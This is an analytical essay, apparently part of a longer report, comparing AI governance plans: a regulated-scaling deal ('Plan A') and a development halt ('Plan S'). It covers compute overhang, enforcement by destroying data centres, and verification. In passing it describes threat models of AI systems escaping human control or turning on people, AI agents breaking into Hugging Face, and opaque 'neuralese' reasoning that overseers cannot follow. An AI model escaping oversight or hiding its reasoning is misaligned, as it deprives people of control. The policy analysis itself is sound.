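Tom Davidson disputes Lifland's claim that a collapse would do less harm under Plan A. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that the plan holds back an intelligence explosion while building up fuel for one. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress keeps accelerating.

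Progress in the scenario comes mostly from chips. The world's computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so by the start of 2033 it has grown by a factor of 125. It grows fivefold again in the next year, then about 1.6-fold a year for six years, for a combined factor of 79 over those seven years. Davidson rounds both factors to 100, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030.

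He attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. One in 2040, after four, would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster for each tenfold increase. The table applies both figures to an explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power of 2030.

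| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Duration if each tenfold increase makes it 5 times faster | Duration if each tenfold increase makes it 3 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The calculation uses all the chips in the world, but no single competitor would have them all. Davidson reports that in the scenario the United States holds 80% of computing power before the deal and 35% in 2040, while China goes from 8% to 20%. If the explosion in 2030 would have run on the American share, an American government that pooled all the country's chips in 2040 would have about 4,400 times as much computing power, and a Chinese government that did the same would have about 2,500 times as much. At Davidson's rate, the explosion would be about 350 times faster in the American case and 240 times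 faster in the Chinese one, so a year of progress would still take only a day or two.

Nobody has observed how AI research responds to a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, so the figures for 2040 are very speculative. Some experiments might take days no matter how many chips were available. But the 2033 figures require much less extrapolation, and even Kokotajlo's lower rate would leave governments about six weeks instead of a year to respond.

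Davidson points to two other things that would fuel an explosion if the deal collapsed. Everyone would have read about the algorithms that governments had banned, so a country that broke the deal could start using them almost at once. Plan A also deliberately helps more companies and countries reach the frontier, so a collapse would leave many more of them able to start an explosion.

This restores the reward for being ahead, which Plan A is designed to remove. While the deal holds, a company gains little from a slight lead. But a government that expects the deal to fail could gain a decisive advantage within days by breaking it first, and would have to worry that others were thinking the same. Davidson thinks this fear could itself tempt a government to break the deal first.

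The extra speed matters less if an ordinary race would already have been very dangerous. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 was 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the new data centres could create most of the danger. In the notation used for Lifland's argument, b would then become negative, and a high chance of failure would become a reason to prefer a halt.

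If governments halted training but let factories keep making chips, the chips would still pile up. Davidson's objection therefore applies to Plan S too, unless the plan also limits chip production or destroys chips.

### Would governments destroy the data centres?

Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to meet Davidson's objection, but he sees three ways the threat could fail. Inspectors might take several days to notice cheating, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country might use those days to disable its kill switches, prepare to defend its data centres and copy its new model somewhere else. Davidson worries most about the third possibility, that the other government might decide not to act.

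Fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking each other with nuclear weapons. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. The economic damage from punishing the United States would be certain and immediate, and it would be enormous because the plan applies the same threat to chip factories and robots. Davidson thinks these targets would by then make up most of the physical economy.

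The punishment would also leave China relatively weaker. Before it, China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. Afterwards, they would be left with reserves in the pre-deal ratio of 8 to 80. By the same figures, the destruction would help the United States if China cheated. The threat should therefore be more believable against China than against the United States, which is a problem because the deal depends on deterring both.

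More participants would make it even harder. If Europe caught up, it would have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country alone could stop a European intelligence explosion.

Kokotajlo treats the arrangement as a fail-safe, and thinks Plan A could go ahead without it, though at more risk. He told Lawfare that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres, so switches would give them a less dangerous way to disable them. If soldiers were about to capture a data centre, its owners would probably wreck the chips themselves. This reasoning seems plausible if relations broke down openly, for example over Taiwan, but less convincing for secret cheating, where the other government would have to start the confrontation on uncertain evidence.

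Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a person first. That would make the threat more believable. A false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy, so governments might be even less willing to sign.

### Scaling through software

Davidson's preferred alternative reverses Plan A's method. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Less computing power would be available for a race, so a pause would be easier to maintain and a collapse less dangerous.

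This has a safety drawback. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in words people can read, but those with few would be more tempted to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, long strings of numbers that people can't follow. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so secret projects would benefit more from permitted research. Davidson suggests reducing leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only on very large systems.

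He isn't sure which method is safer, but Forethought leans towards starting with software because it is easier to change course. If software scaling goes badly, governments can allow more chips, though these would take time to build. If they start with chips and later discover that they can't detect violations in time, they would have to persuade companies to destroy very expensive data centres and factories.

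That argument is fairly strong, but supervision would be harder under software scaling. Most of Plan A's verification relies on inspectors counting chips, but a better algorithm may be a few pages of text. A licensing authority that let software improve would have to measure what each new model could do, and companies would have reason to dispute its measurements.

### The case for a simpler rule

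Supporters of a halt think Plan A requires better judgement than governments have. One critic sums up Plan S as a rule against training new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators must keep deciding which training runs are safe while companies push ahead with the next ones. The critic thinks nobody knows how to write rules that separate good safety arguments from bad ones, and that Plan A makes sense only if governance turns out surprisingly well.

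Small risks can add up over repeated decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators approve 50 major training runs over five years, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a disastrous mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Real mistakes might not be independent, and containment might catch some of them. A halt would avoid these decisions until it ended. Another critic sees much the same risk in relying on dozens of companies to apply the best safety techniques every time.

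The critics also want to break the companies' momentum. Plan A pauses new training for about a year while governments set up inspections, then lets it resume. The critic who worries about judgement thinks it would take several years for people to start treating the training of a new AI as dangerous. Under the prize argument, a short pause wouldn't give that stigma time to form, and companies would keep their teams and investors for the restart.

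A halt also has an obvious limit, the strongest model that already exists. Two governments that distrust each other can agree to build nothing stronger without first agreeing on how much stronger would be safe. Once they allow one step past that limit, either can argue for the next. One critic calls such a limit a Schelling fence, meaning one that people keep to because everyone can see it and any other would look arbitrary. It might seem less natural to the Chinese government, since stopping at existing models would preserve any lead American companies had. The MIRI agreement does not base its limit on the leading model, but its limit on training is below some existing models.

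The Plan A team replies that a long wait looks risky, because members of one side of the debate have run war games of similar agreements and found that the agreements often broke down. The team also argues that a secret project is more dangerous during a halt. Under Plan A, one member estimates that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected by 2040. Everyone else would probably have comparable AI by then. If legal development had stopped, the same project might end up far ahead of everyone.

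The two sides disagree most about whether AI at top-expert level could solve alignment. Lifland expects such AI to do a lot of useful work. The critics think that any AI good enough for the hardest parts of the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that today's AI is improving at the wrong things. One critic predicts that millions of such systems would escape human control whatever the inspectors did. If that is right, the quantity *a* in the earlier comparison is very large, and Plan A loses even if deals seldom last.

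The two sides disagree less about politics. A defender of Plan A thinks a halt is probably a little harder to achieve, but concedes that it might appeal more to voters who dislike technology in general. A supporter of a halt replies that both plans need nearly all the same inspections, and that stopping would then take only two or three more steps. That seems right for monitoring chips and data centres, but a halt would hurt companies more, so they would fight it harder.

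### Who decides what is allowed

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor each other but explains little about how they would settle disagreements. At one point in the scenario, a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", judges a training method unsafe. A reviewer objects that international agreements usually exist to replace that kind of bargaining with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Leaders would be reluctant to let a rival cripple their economy if the only step before that was an argument between presidents.

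The trigger for destruction is also unclear. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but governments might have to rely on experts who often disagree to recognise a dangerous AI project. The reviewer expects governments to worry that a rival would use the threat for another purpose, or that an unstable leader would carry it out for no good reason.

Most disputes would be much less dramatic. Another participant in the debate imagines that an Indian company publishes a training method meant to make its AI smoother to use, and India's regulator approves it. Academics start to feel that the model has become smarter, although the standard tests don't show it, and they suspect that the company left something out of its paper. Meanwhile, the American regulator handles complaints about European and Brazilian models and defends its own companies against complaints from China and India.

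Disputes like these could revive competition. A ceiling on capability works as a common rule only if everyone measures capability the same way. If each country judges its own companies, each has a reason to be lenient, and a company can get ahead by finding improvements that the tests miss. A compute threshold would be easier to check, but it would not account for those improvements.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought that publishing research and making data centres easy to destroy would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to work out everything else as they went. That may be true, but it would only show that Plan A is better than no agreement. A halt would postpone most of these disputes, which is an advantage over Plan A, but governments would still have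 to settle them before building stronger AI.

### What should end a halt?

Plan S is meant to be temporary. The version Lifland finds most appealing would stop development for at least three to five years, then allow scaling at a much slower pace than Plan A. Another supporter of a halt wants it to last more than 25 years. Lifland thinks that even if a deal were very stable, people should aim to build superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years because of other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

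A halt's planned ending affects what companies do from the first day, because they can prepare for a fixed date, as Finke warned. At the 10% annual return used earlier, a place in the top tier worth 100 today is worth 75 if it becomes available in three years, 62 if it takes five, and less than 6 if it takes 30. A company would have good reason to keep its researchers and data centres through a short halt, but hardly any to keep them through a very long one.

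Governments are harder to discourage, since they may care more about security than financial returns. During a halt, each could train engineers and secure electricity supplies without breaking a rule against training AI. These preparations wouldn't make AI stronger yet, but they could speed up the eventual race, as could the chips that worry Davidson.

A halt that ends when researchers meet a condition gives companies no date to plan for, but companies would still have the incentive Finke describes to satisfy the condition without serving its purpose. A condition that is harder to fake than a test score would be better, such as several years in which independent researchers correctly predicted how new systems would behave. But there would be no new frontier systems during a halt. Researchers could test their methods on smaller models, but they wouldn't know whether the results carried over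 to larger ones.

The condition for ending a halt should also open the top tier to all qualified developers at once. If the first company to prove its system safe could restart before the others, the halt would become a race to produce the proof. Developers would gain much less by preparing early if they all restarted together, under a low ceiling and with published research. This common rule would look a lot like Plan A. A defender of Plan A makes a similar point, asking whether a governing body that started approving AI development wouldn't simply have adopted Plan A. Supporters of a halt don't really dispute this, but they think governments should reach that stage later and more carefully.

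The halt might also never end by agreement, since under the MIRI proposal the United States and China could each veto a restart. A member of the Plan A team imagines a halt that included dismantling the chip industry, where in 2040 talks about restarting are dragging on while a secret project with 100,000 chips is a few years from automating AI research. A government that suspected this might leave the agreement even though it would have preferred a joint restart. Plan A has the same weakness at its pause in the mid-2030s, and many more companies would be ready to take advantage of it.

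### The evidence in scenarios and personal probabilities

The probabilities in this debate are the judgements of a few well-informed people, and there are no past AI agreements to check them against. They also change quickly. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Kokotajlo raised his estimate that something like Plan A would happen from 15% to 18% and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. His median date for the arrival of highly advanced AI has moved from 2027 to 2030 and then to 2028. It is reasonable to revise estimates in response to events, but when they shift this much, a small difference between two of them means very little.

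In Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world follows Plan A. If the deal has a 50% chance of failing by 2040, a failed deal leads to catastrophe at most about 30% of the time, even if every catastrophe follows a failure. Yet he thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. He may expect the research done before a collapse, or the destruction of data centres, to make the aftermath much safer than today's race. Or the 15% may assume that the deal mostly holds. Davidson's objection suggests that the aftermath would be worse, so it is much more damaging if the first explanation is right.

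A scenario can show whether the parts of a plan fit together. Working through Plan A year by year forced the team to explain what would happen to all the new chips if the deal collapsed, a problem they might have missed in a short policy paper. But the scenario assumes that the American government makes good choices, while other countries act in their own interests. It can't show how likely those choices are, or whether licensed companies would accept the ceiling instead of lobbying against it.

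Scenario writers also have to leave things out. Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, since he thinks strict American rules could come first and make a deal more likely. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies. If it did, competition between licensed companies would matter much less, and competition between the two governments would matter more.

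Kokotajlo would like governments to test these plans in war games, where one player tries to make the plan fail. He gives the example of a Japanese rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the officer playing the Americans positioned his fleet to the north and badly defeated the Japanese side. The planners decided that the real Americans wouldn't know the Japanese were coming, but the Americans did know. In a similar test of Plan A, someone could play a government that secretly prepares to break the deal. For Plan S, someone could play a government that obeys the halt and uses it to prepare for the restart.
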